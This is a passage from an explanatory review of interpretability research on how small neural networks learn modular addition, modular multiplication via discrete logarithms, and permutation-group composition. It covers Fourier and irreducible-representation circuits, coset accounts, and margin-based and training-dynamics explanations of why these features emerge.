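Their other measurements support a somewhat weaker conclusion. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.77 in gradient symmetricity, not much less than the 0.97 difference between the ordinary transformer and the plain network that adds embeddings. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also received waves in a + b, which means attention had already done part of the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had found products in both attention and the neurons. The newer results suggest that the neurons usually do most of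 the multiplication, and that ordinary attention has a smaller but real effect.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Clock and Pizza had become a standard counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the claim that different networks trained on similar problems learn the same features and algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

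The Chinese remainder theorem lets one replace addition modulo a large number with addition modulo smaller factors that have no common factor. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so one can add mod 91 by adding mod 7 and mod 13 separately, then finding the only number from 0 to 90 that has both remainders. If the remainders are 3 mod 7 and 10 mod 13, that number is 10. Those of these numbers with the same remainder mod 7 form a coset, as do those with the same remainder mod 13, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

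A wave can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Mod 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 steps, so it has the same value at all 11 numbers with a given remainder mod 6. But 67 is prime, and there a wave of frequency 11 never repeats exactly. A step of 6 takes it through 66/67 of a cycle, so c − 12, c − 6, c, c + 6 and c + 12 all have similar values. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In general, if the frequency f shares no factor with the modulus n, let d be the number for which fd leaves remainder 1 mod n. An approximate coset around c is then

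{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

for some whole numbers k₁ and k₂. For frequency 11 mod 67, d is 61, which is the same as a step of −6. If f and n do share a factor, the definition first divides both by their greatest common factor, and each step then leads from one exact coset to the next.

In the proposed algorithm, neurons with different phases respond to different approximate cosets and raise the logits of the numbers in those cosets. As in the Clock algorithm, only the correct answer gets strong support from every frequency.

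McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies this requires. Suppose a network has m frequencies, chosen at random and equally strong, so that the right answer scores m. A wrong candidate s places away scores close to m only if fs/n is close to a whole number for every frequency f. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as m grows, and there are only n − 1 wrong candidates, so a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough. Their formula states that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

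m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 50% chance of a lead of about 0.16m, this reduces to m > ln n. With n = 113, that requires at least five frequencies, which is the number Nanda and colleagues' main network used.

The derivation is partly heuristic. It replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which overstates the right answer's lead when x is large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, gives the same log n growth without this step. The result shows how many frequencies are enough but doesn't explain why training would stop there.

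McCracken and colleagues tested far more networks than earlier studies had. They counted frequencies in plain networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in both types of transformer with moduli from 7 to 4,013, including primes and powers of two. The counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. The researchers also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, with ten runs at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Accuracy stayed at 100% over much of this range. In plain networks, waves in a and b were enough in every layer, while the later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b.

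Networks with one-hot inputs and a single layer of neurons were an exception, using all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies, as in Gromov's solution. Adding another layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The researchers had originally expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact Chinese remainder theorem. For addition mod 66, that would mean finding remainders mod 2, 3 and 11. Networks did favour frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these alongside several that don't. Neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike, which led the researchers to the idea of approximate cosets.

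### One algorithm or a looser description

The best argument for a single algorithm is that one description fits networks that had seemed unrelated, including some whose embeddings did not appear circular. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the others formed lines or looping curves when plotted. McCracken and colleagues reproduced such plots and found that each combined two directions with different frequencies, while directions with the same frequency formed a circle.

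They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. The idea has also been useful beyond modular addition. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) describes a multidimensional version for tasks that consist of several additions mod p side by side. Approximate cosets also include the exact cosets that other researchers found in networks trained on permutations.

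The counterargument is that the shared description leaves out much of what an algorithm normally specifies. An approximate coset can be very large. For example, the frequency-11 wave mod 67 is positive at 33 of the 67 numbers, which all belong to one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about cosets, so the theorem adds little to the finding that the neurons are sinusoidal. The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also loose, because each smaller sum in that theorem has an exact answer, while a single frequency here usually gives only a range of likely answers.

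The description also isn't enough to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. With only one circle left, the Pizza network failed at particular values of a − b, while the Clock network did not. Anyone who wants to predict errors or repair a network needs to know which of the two circuits it uses.

These networks could have memorised the table or used some other arithmetic, yet they consistently use sinusoidal neurons, usually at a few frequencies, and add up their outputs. It is reasonable to call this one algorithm in the sense of a general strategy, but Clock and Pizza use different sequences of operations to turn a and b into an answer, and trained transformers often fall somewhere between the two.

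### Recurrent networks and image generators

The same strategy appears in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on addition mod 113 and found the same six frequencies in its embedding, internal states and output weights. Deleting any one of them from the output weights left accuracy above 99%. Deleting three reduced it to 87.3%, four to 28.3%, and all six to chance. The final state contained waves in a + b, with errors below 2%. A Pizza signal would fit much less well, so the result looks like the Clock's, although Rangamani did not trace how the network forms the necessary products. Other runs, with different amounts of training data, used six to eight frequencies.

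In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stood for 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum mod 23. When each letter always had the same picture, the model used four frequencies. The attention weights and the vectors they multiplied both contained periodic functions of the inputs. Their products matched the Clock's trigonometric identities, which explained 87 to 96% of the variance in the relevant signals. This evidence is weaker than Rangamani's because it comes from fitted patterns rather than from deleting frequencies.

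With 256 different pictures of each letter, the model needed an extra layer before attention. With that layer, it drew the right letter for 94% of unseen sums. It did the arithmetic early in the drawing process. When Kim and colleagues inserted a partly noisy picture of a wrong letter during the first steps, the model could still change it to the right one. When they inserted it at step 20 of 50 or later, the model never corrected it, and by then the model's activity was no longer concentrated in a few frequencies.

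## Modular multiplication and permutations

Small transformers also learn to multiply mod p, but researchers at first could not find the few strong frequencies that appear in addition networks. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations mod 97. In the embedding for multiplication, all frequencies were about equally strong, and the cosine parts were larger than the sine parts.

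Another of their experiments suggested that the two networks might do similar arithmetic. They froze the attention and neurons of a network trained on addition, then trained new embeddings and output weights for multiplication. This sped up learning. Freezing the addition network's embedding instead made multiplication harder to learn.

### Turning multiplication into addition

Every prime p has a base whose powers mod p run through all the numbers from 1 to p − 1. For p = 7, one such base is 3, whose powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm.

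| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, base 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. To find 4 × 5 mod 7, we add the base-3 logarithms of 4 and 5, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, or 3 mod 6. The answer is 6, because 3³ = 27 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7, as does 4 × 5 = 20. The exponents wrap at 6 instead of 7 because 3⁶ leaves remainder 1, so the powers start again. Zero is not a power of 3, so it needs separate treatment.

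A network can therefore multiply by rotation if its embedding places each number at an angle proportional to its discrete logarithm. The embedding can represent this order as easily as any other. This would explain why the frozen layers transferred between tasks but the frozen embeddings did not.

The ordinary DFT hides such an arrangement almost perfectly. Take the simplest wave in the logarithm mod 7, which is +1 for even logarithms and −1 for odd ones. In logarithm order (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5) it reads +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, a single frequency. In numerical order from 0 to 6, with a 0 for the number zero, it becomes

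0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1.

The DFT of this list has size √7 (about 2.65) at all six non-zero frequencies. A classical result on Gauss sums extends this to every prime, showing that a cosine and sine of the logarithm, taken together, have equal strength at every non-zero frequency of the ordinary DFT. A network that used a single frequency of the logarithm would therefore appear, in the ordinary DFT, to use all the non-zero frequencies equally.

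The cosine bias may have the same origin. A wave of even frequency in the logarithm has the same value at a and −a, so its ordinary DFT contains only cosines, while a wave of odd frequency gives only sines. Networks that relied mainly on even frequencies would show the bias that Furuta and colleagues saw, although their paper did not test this explanation.

### The discrete-log Clock

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer on multiplication mod 113 with the architecture and training settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. Nguyen dropped the row for zero from the trained embedding, sorted the remaining rows by discrete logarithm to base 3, and took the DFT. This amounts to the Fourier transform on the multiplicative group, the numbers 1 to 112 under multiplication mod 113.

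| Measure | Numerical order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum (0 if all frequencies are equal, near 1 if very few dominate) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies over five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four strong frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Many neurons that had looked noisy showed diagonal stripes after the same sorting, because their activations varied with the sum of the two logarithms. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven strong frequencies each. Spectra were also sparse in about 80% of the runs mod 113 with different random starts.

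This is good evidence that the network uses logarithms, but weaker evidence about how it adds them, because the Pizza algorithm would also produce a few strong frequencies and neurons tuned to one frequency each. Nguyen reports no causal interventions, but deleting frequency 47 would be a precise one, and it should make the network confuse each answer with its negative. The logarithm of −1 is 56, so negating an answer shifts its logarithm by 56 steps. Waves of the other three frequencies, 2, 8 and 56, all complete a whole number of cycles in 56 steps, so only the wave of frequency 47 changes.

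In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) sorted a trained network's weights by logarithm, mod 97, and found that its neurons became periodic. They also wrote down explicit weights for multiplication by applying the logarithm to Gromov's solution for addition. Like Gromov's, those weights use all frequencies, and sorting can't reduce that number. Nguyen later showed that a trained transformer needs only a few frequencies. Nguyen also writes that earlier studies had analysed multiplication only with the ordinary DFT, which is true of Furuta and colleagues but not of Doshi, He and colleagues.

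Separate evidence comes from how weights change during training. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) found the main directions in which a transformer's attention weights were moving, nudged the weights along each one, and measured which input pairs this affected most. For multiplication mod 97, the strongest frequency along the leading direction accounted for 5.4% of the strength when Xu grouped the pairs by their product, and 32% when grouped by the sum of their logarithms. An even spread would give 2.1%. When Xu applied the logarithm to an addition network as a control, the concentration fell to 20–30% of its previous value.

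An analyst who uses the wrong basis can therefore mistake a simple mechanism for a complicated one. A flat spectrum shows only that the pattern isn't simple in that basis. Here analysts could use the task to choose a better basis, because mathematicians already knew how to turn multiplication into addition.

### Which polynomials networks learn

Some other formulas mod p are harder to learn. Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on 30% of the pairs learned a² + b², (a + b)² and ab + a + b, but not a² + ab + b². They attributed the difference to whether a formula factors into sums or differences of a and b, and counted sums of powers as another easy case.

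Doshi and colleagues proposed a more general rule, that networks learn formulas of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), which transform each input separately, add the results and transform the sum. For multiplication of non-zero numbers, g₁ and g₂ are logarithms and h raises the base to the power of their sum. The formula ab + a + b fits because it equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. The formula a² + ab + b² can't be written this way mod 97. It factors into (a − 35b)(a − 61b), but each factor contains both a and b, so taking logarithms doesn't separate them.

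The rule describes what networks learn easily in training, but they can compute more than that. Doshi and colleagues combined their hand-built addition and multiplication networks into larger ones that can handle any polynomial. Furuta and colleagues' transformers also learned a² + ab + b² when trained on 80% of the pairs, and training them on a² + b² and (a + b)² at the same time helped them learn it from 30%.

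A network can also learn a formula without developing a simple Fourier spectrum. Xu trained networks to compute a² + b² and found no dominant frequency in any of the five Fourier bases tried. Products of additive and multiplicative waves explained 16% of the variance in the network's response, compared with 4% for the waves alone. The improvement fits the identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, but most of the variance remains unexplained.

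### Groups and irreducible representations

Addition mod p and multiplication of the non-zero numbers mod p both form groups, which are sets with an operation that can be composed and undone. The order of the inputs doesn't matter in either group, but it does for permutations, the ways of shuffling a set of objects. For example, swapping the first two of three cards and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

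A representation of a group assigns a square matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to composing the two elements. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that can't be split into smaller representations.

The six shuffles of three objects give a small example. Each shuffle reorders a list of three numbers, which a 3-by-3 matrix can do. These matrices all leave the list (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so that direction splits off as a 1-by-1 representation in which every shuffle is the number 1. The lists that add up to zero form a plane. In this plane the objects correspond to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the shuffles to its rotations and reflections. For example:

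```
cycle all three:  -0.5    -0.866      swap two:  1   0
                   0.866  -0.5                   0  -1
```

No line in the plane stays in place under all six shuffles, so this 2-by-2 representation is irreducible. The remaining irrep, called the sign, is 1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

For addition mod n, the irreducible representations (irreps) are the Fourier modes. The mode with frequency k represents a as a matrix that rotates by the angle 2πka/n. The matrix's entries are the cosine and sine of that angle, up to sign, and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the two trigonometric identities in the Clock algorithm.

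### Composing matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve all such tasks with a generalised version of the Clock. The embedding converts a and b to irrep matrices, the neurons multiply them, and the output scores each candidate c by the trace of the matrix for composing a with b and then undoing c. The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when the matrix changes nothing, and this happens when c is the right answer. In the triangle irrep, the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and two score −1. For a rotation, the trace is twice the cosine of the angle, which gives the Clock's logits.

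Their main test was S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects, in a network with one layer of 128 neurons. The network used two irreps, the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard irrep, the five-object version of the triangle. The sign needs one dimension and the standard irrep, whose matrices are 4-by-4, needs 16, so together they need 17 of the 120 available dimensions. Those 17 accounted for almost all of the variance in the embeddings, and the two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

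The neurons contained terms that matched the irrep matrices for a, for b and for their composition. The composition terms made up only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons for the standard irrep, but removing them raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. Removing the other terms had no effect.

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, including addition mod 113, the symmetries of regular polygons and the permutations of six objects. In both transformers and plain networks, a few irreps explained nearly everything in the embeddings. But which irreps the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied between runs. Among 50 networks trained on S5, the permutations of five objects, that differed only in their random initialization, most learned the sign and standard irreps, some learned others, and none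 learned the six-dimensional irrep. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which every network would learn the same features.

### Tracking positions

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

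The most common type of subgroup consists of the shuffles that leave one place alone. Its cosets are sets such as "all shuffles that move the object in place 5 to place 1". Suppose a neuron tracks whether two shuffles together make that move. The first moves the object from place 5 to some place m, and the second moves whatever is in some place m′ to place 1, so together they make the move exactly when m = m′. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron receives 2m − 6 from the first shuffle and 6 − 2m′ from the second. The total, 2(m − m′), is zero exactly when the places match.

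Because the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, it is active only when m is larger than m′. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when m is smaller. When either is active, the network can rule out the 24 shuffles in that coset. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final place identify any shuffle of five objects. The cosets are exact, unlike the approximate ones McCracken and colleagues describe for addition.

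Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing 128 trained S5 networks in ways for which it makes definite predictions.

| Change | Reason for the prediction | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two embeddings | Each holds a different kind of coset | 1% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | Matching places still cancel | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | Matching places no longer cancel | 0% |
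| Replace the neurons' nonlinearity with the absolute value | Every mismatch now activates the neuron | 100% |

The last change is the most distinctive because it lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, whereas altering the nonlinearity of a trained network would normally damage the network.

Stander and colleagues also argued that Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits cosets equally well. A short calculation shows this for the logits. The number of objects that a candidate c sends to the same place as the correct shuffle equals the trace of the 5-by-5 matrix for "the correct shuffle, then c undone", which is always the standard irrep's trace plus 1. A network that counts matching positions therefore produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version, and found no sign of matrix multiplication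 in the neurons except for the sign irrep, where it is ordinary multiplication by 1 or −1.

### A combined account and a proof of accuracy

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two descriptions apply to the same weights. The matrices of the triangle irrep permute the triangle's three corners, and those of the standard irrep of S5 permute five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's input weights depend on where a shuffle sends one of these points, measured along a fixed direction. The weights are combinations of irrep entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and they take one value per coset because all the shuffles in a coset send the point to the same place.

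A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of points, which makes 25 for the standard irrep. Each neuron's activation is the difference between the two points' heights along the fixed direction, or zero if that difference is negative. Its output weights lower the score of any candidate answer that would make the two points coincide. The right answer makes only identical points coincide, and their height difference is zero, so it gets no penalty. With three objects and heights of 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1.

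This also helps explain why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned the standard four-dimensional irrep of S5 much more often than the other four-dimensional one. The latter needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the irreps of S5, the number of points an irrep needs was a better predictor than its dimension of how often networks learned it.

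Wu and colleagues then tested their explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. From a trained network's weights, their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In the idealised network, the right answer's logit exceeds the next-highest by the same margin for every input pair, so the program can find that margin from one pair. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every input pair where the margin is larger than the possible difference.

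The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 S5 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 input pairs. The time saved is trivial at this size, but a program can take the shortcut only if the explanation correctly describes how the network works. For about half of the networks, the program proved nothing. In many of those, Wu and colleagues found departures from the explanation, such as missing pairs of points or a direction that varied between neurons. A similar program based on cosets alone gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that this result doesn't refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

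### What remains disputed

Researchers still disagree about whether these networks multiply matrices. They can recover the composed matrix from the neurons' activity, and the network stops answering correctly when that matrix is removed. But in Wu and colleagues' circuit, each neuron only compares two positions, and the output layer adds up the comparisons to produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues left the multiplication step largely unexplained, so their evidence doesn't establish how the composed matrix arises.

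The causal tests are also less decisive than they first appeared. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, and the results changed in the same directions. The tests could have ruled out the coset account, but passing them supports it only modestly. Cosets alone don't explain why each neuron contains a single irrep, since functions that are constant on cosets usually mix several. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron of a simplified network to a single irrep.

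It is also unclear how much the choice of irrep varies. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated from the S5 composition table alone that the two four-dimensional irreps are the smallest that can distinguish all 120 shuffles. All 20 of their ordinary runs settled on the same one, the irrep of the coset circuit, whereas Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs were less consistent. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to that irrep's 16 dimensions from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. When they removed every irrep that can distinguish all the shuffles, the networks got only 149 of 8,640 test pairs right, exactly the number calculated in advance.

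They could not explain why the same irrep always won. It plausibly wins because it needs fewer neurons, but the preference is easy to overturn. In an ordinary random start, each of the two irreps accounts for about 13% of the embedding's squared size. Raising the other irrep's initial share to 18% made that irrep win in all ten runs.

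## Why training on these tasks selects Fourier features

A network can add mod p perfectly without any Fourier features. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives weights for a network that memorises the addition table. It has a single layer of neurons, two for each pair of inputs (a, b), and each neuron squares the sum of what it receives. For 5 + 9, one neuron receives 1 if a = 5 and 1 if b = 9, and the other receives 1 if a = 5 and −1 if b = 9. The first square minus the second is 4 for that pair and 0 for every other pair, so the two neurons can raise the logit for the right answer without affecting any other sum. All frequencies are equally strong in these weights.

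Trained networks of the same design learn sines and cosines instead. Some theories explain this by comparing the solutions a network could end up with, and others by tracking how the weights change during training.

### The solution with the largest margin

For one pair of inputs, the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit. A network's margin is the smallest of these values over all pairs. Any network that answers every pair correctly can increase its margin by scaling up its weights, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same norm. The maximum-margin solution is the network with the largest margin at that norm.

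A theorem that Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 connects training to this solution. If training penalises large weights only very slightly, the weights that minimise the loss plus the penalty are close to a maximum-margin solution. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds those weights.

Morwani and colleagues calculated the maximum-margin solutions for addition modulo an odd prime p in networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. In every such solution, each neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, as in Gromov's solution. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

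The reason for single frequencies lies in how a neuron contributes to the margin. Suppose it receives u(a) from one input and v(b) from the other, and has output weight w(c) for candidate c. Its square is u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). The first term can't help on average, because for any given a, the right answer is equally often each of the p candidates. The same is true of the second term. The contribution of the product term to the right answer's average lead is proportional to

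Σ U(k) V(k) W(−k),

where U, V and W are the DFTs of the weights and the sum runs over all non-zero frequencies. Each frequency contributes a product of three coefficients, but the size of the weights depends on the squares of those coefficients. A frequency with a share s of the neuron's squared size can therefore contribute at most an amount proportional to s^(3/2). A neuron that puts everything into one frequency gets 1 unit, while one that divides its weights equally between two gets 2 × 0.5^(3/2), or about 0.71. The rule for the phases makes the product as large as possible.

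Every frequency gives the right answer the same average lead over the wrong ones, but the margin is the lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the earlier example of 5 + 4 mod 7, a network with only frequency 1 would score the right answer 1.17 above the average wrong answer, but only 0.38 above the highest-scoring one. If it spread the same total output evenly over all three frequencies, the right answer would lead every wrong answer by 1.17. This is the largest possible margin, because the smallest lead can't exceed the average.

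This argument works only if dividing the output among many neurons does not increase the penalty on the weights, but under ordinary weight decay it does. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight but the usual penalty, the sum of squared weights, by only four. The usual penalty therefore favours a few large neurons. Morwani and colleagues instead used the L2,3 norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, so that penalty and output grow at the same rate. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, call this the natural norm for squaring neurons. For ReLU neurons, which replace negative totals with zero, the ordinary penalty already grows at the same rate as the output.

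Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem by training networks of 500 neurons on the full addition table mod 71. With squaring neurons and the L2,3 penalty, almost all of each neuron's strength was at one frequency, all frequencies were about equally common, and the margin approached the predicted value. With ReLU neurons and the ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of a typical neuron's strength, so the result seems to hold approximately for networks the proof doesn't cover. By the L2,3 measure, the memorising network's margin at p = 71 is only about a sixth of the maximum, even with the best rescaling of its weights, and the gap grows roughly with √p.

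A similar theorem covers permutations of up to five objects. It predicts that each neuron uses a single irrep and that the network as a whole uses every irrep except the trivial one, which maps every element to the number 1. The proof requires 1,190 neurons for five objects, and a trained network with 2,000 neurons matched the prediction. Chughtai and colleagues' networks, which used only a few irreps, had 128 neurons.

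The prediction that every frequency appears also fits the networks McCracken and colleagues examined that have one-hot inputs and a single layer of neurons. It does not fit Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which has five key frequencies, or the other deeper networks, in which the number of frequencies grows only with log n.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers mod p, using neurons that raise their input totals to the k-th power. The best solution again has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency, but the proof requires 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, four times as many for each additional input. The neuron count grows this fast because the cosine of (the sum of k angles minus the candidate answer's angle) expands into 2^k products of sines and cosines, and building each product from k-th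 powers takes 2^(k−1) neurons.

For sums of four numbers mod 47, the formula gives 2,944 neurons. Li and colleagues trained a network of that size, and its neurons had nearly pure frequencies, spread almost evenly over all 23. They also found cosine patterns in the attention weights of one-layer transformers, which their theorem does not cover. In another experiment, grokking became less pronounced as the number of inputs rose from two to five. But they also reduced the modulus from 97 to 5 to keep the tables similar in size, so the number of inputs may not be the cause.

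### How one frequency takes over a neuron

Margin maximisation identifies the best solution but doesn't explain how training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He et al.) tracks the weights during training. The main experiment trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on the complete addition table mod 23, using the same input weights for both numbers. After training, each neuron had a single dominant frequency, and all 11 frequencies were present. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, as the sum rule gives when the two input phases are equal. Among neurons of the same frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, and all neurons had similar strengths.

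As in Gromov's solution, the even spread cancels the unwanted terms that depend on a neuron's phase. For squaring neurons with perfectly balanced phases and equally common frequencies, He and colleagues proved that the logit for candidate c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 9 mod 23, the right answer, 14, scores 10.5. The candidates 10 and 18 score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The two false peaks come from the same fading factor as in the Pizza algorithm. They do no harm once the weights are large enough, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities then gives nearly everything to the highest score.

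He and colleagues also replaced the trained network's ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to about 4% (chance level) with x or x³. This fits their explanation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the contributions of the x/2 term cancel when the phases balance.

To explain how the neurons reach this state, they analysed squaring neurons that start with very small weights. While the logits remain close to zero, each neuron changes almost independently of the others, and so does each frequency within a neuron. Let α and β be a frequency's strengths in the input and output weights, and let D be its misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Then, approximately,

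dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

The third equation turns the phases towards alignment, where D = 0. The first two make the frequency's amplitude grow while D is below 90 degrees, fastest when the phases are aligned. If D starts above 90 degrees, the amplitude shrinks until D falls below 90.

Stronger frequencies also grow at a faster relative rate, so a small initial lead grows quickly. Suppose two frequencies are both aligned, with α = √2 β, and one starts 10% stronger. By the time the stronger one has grown about ninetyfold, it is ten times as strong as the other. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's random initial strength and phase determine its chance of dominating. They proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate.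 The evidence for the effect of initial strength comes from simulations.

This theory is closely related to the one about margins. When all logits are small, as they are early in training, reducing the loss is nearly the same as increasing the right answer's average lead. Morwani and colleagues used this same quantity to show that single-frequency neurons are best. The differential equations describe how early training increases it.

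Squaring neurons make the mathematics easier but are harder to train. A few neurons with well-aligned phases grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. ReLU neurons trained more reliably and mostly kept one frequency, with small components at multiples of it, such as three and five times. He and colleagues proved that, in the limit of large p, the components at these multiples in a one-frequency neuron's input weights shrink with the square of the multiple.

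### An account of grokking

He and colleagues then trained the network on 75% of the table with strong weight decay, and it grokked in three stages. The first stage, memorisation, lasted until about step 2,200. By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror image, such as 9 + 5 for 5 + 9, was also in the training set. It learned the remaining training pairs later. Test accuracy reached about 70%, but only because the network treated its two inputs identically, so it was right on test pairs whose mirror image it had trained on and wrong on all the others.

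In the second stage, up to about step 10,000, the weights kept growing because larger weights still reduced the training loss. Meanwhile, weight decay removed most of the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply. In the third stage, the training loss was too small to have much influence. Weight decay slowly removed what was left of these frequencies, and test accuracy approached 100%.

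In Nanda and colleagues' account, weight decay also cleans up after memorisation, but the memorisation itself looks different. Their transformer first fitted its training pairs without using its key frequencies. In He and colleagues' smaller network, single frequencies were already emerging by the end of memorisation, mixed with noise from the others. They describe this as a perturbed Fourier solution that overfits the training data. The two studies used different architectures, moduli and shares of training data, so each account could be right for its own network.

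### Which features come first

One-hot inputs contain all frequencies at equal strength. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some frequencies are stronger than others. For addition mod n, the encoding represents 0 by a list of n numbers and each remaining number by a shifted copy of that list. If the list contains a strong wave of frequency 3, so does every input. The network receives k encoded group elements and has to produce the encoding of their composition.

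The analysis uses a framework called alternating gradient flows, which Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 for networks with vanishingly small initial weights. At first all the neurons are dormant, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output. Each slowly turns towards a pattern that would reduce the error. The neurons that find the most useful pattern then grow rapidly, and the loss drops. This changes the remaining error, so the other dormant neurons turn towards a new pattern. The loss therefore falls in steps, with long flat periods between them.

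Marchetti and colleagues proved that the most useful pattern at each stage is a single irrep. The next irrep to appear is the one with the largest value of

(strength of the irrep in the encoding)^(k+1) / (C × dimension)^((k−1)/2).

Here C is 1 for an irrep that is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 for any other. For addition modulo an odd number, the denominator is the same at every non-zero frequency, so the network learns the frequencies from strongest to weakest in the encoding. Networks with squaring neurons learned the irreps of several groups in the predicted order, including non-commutative groups.

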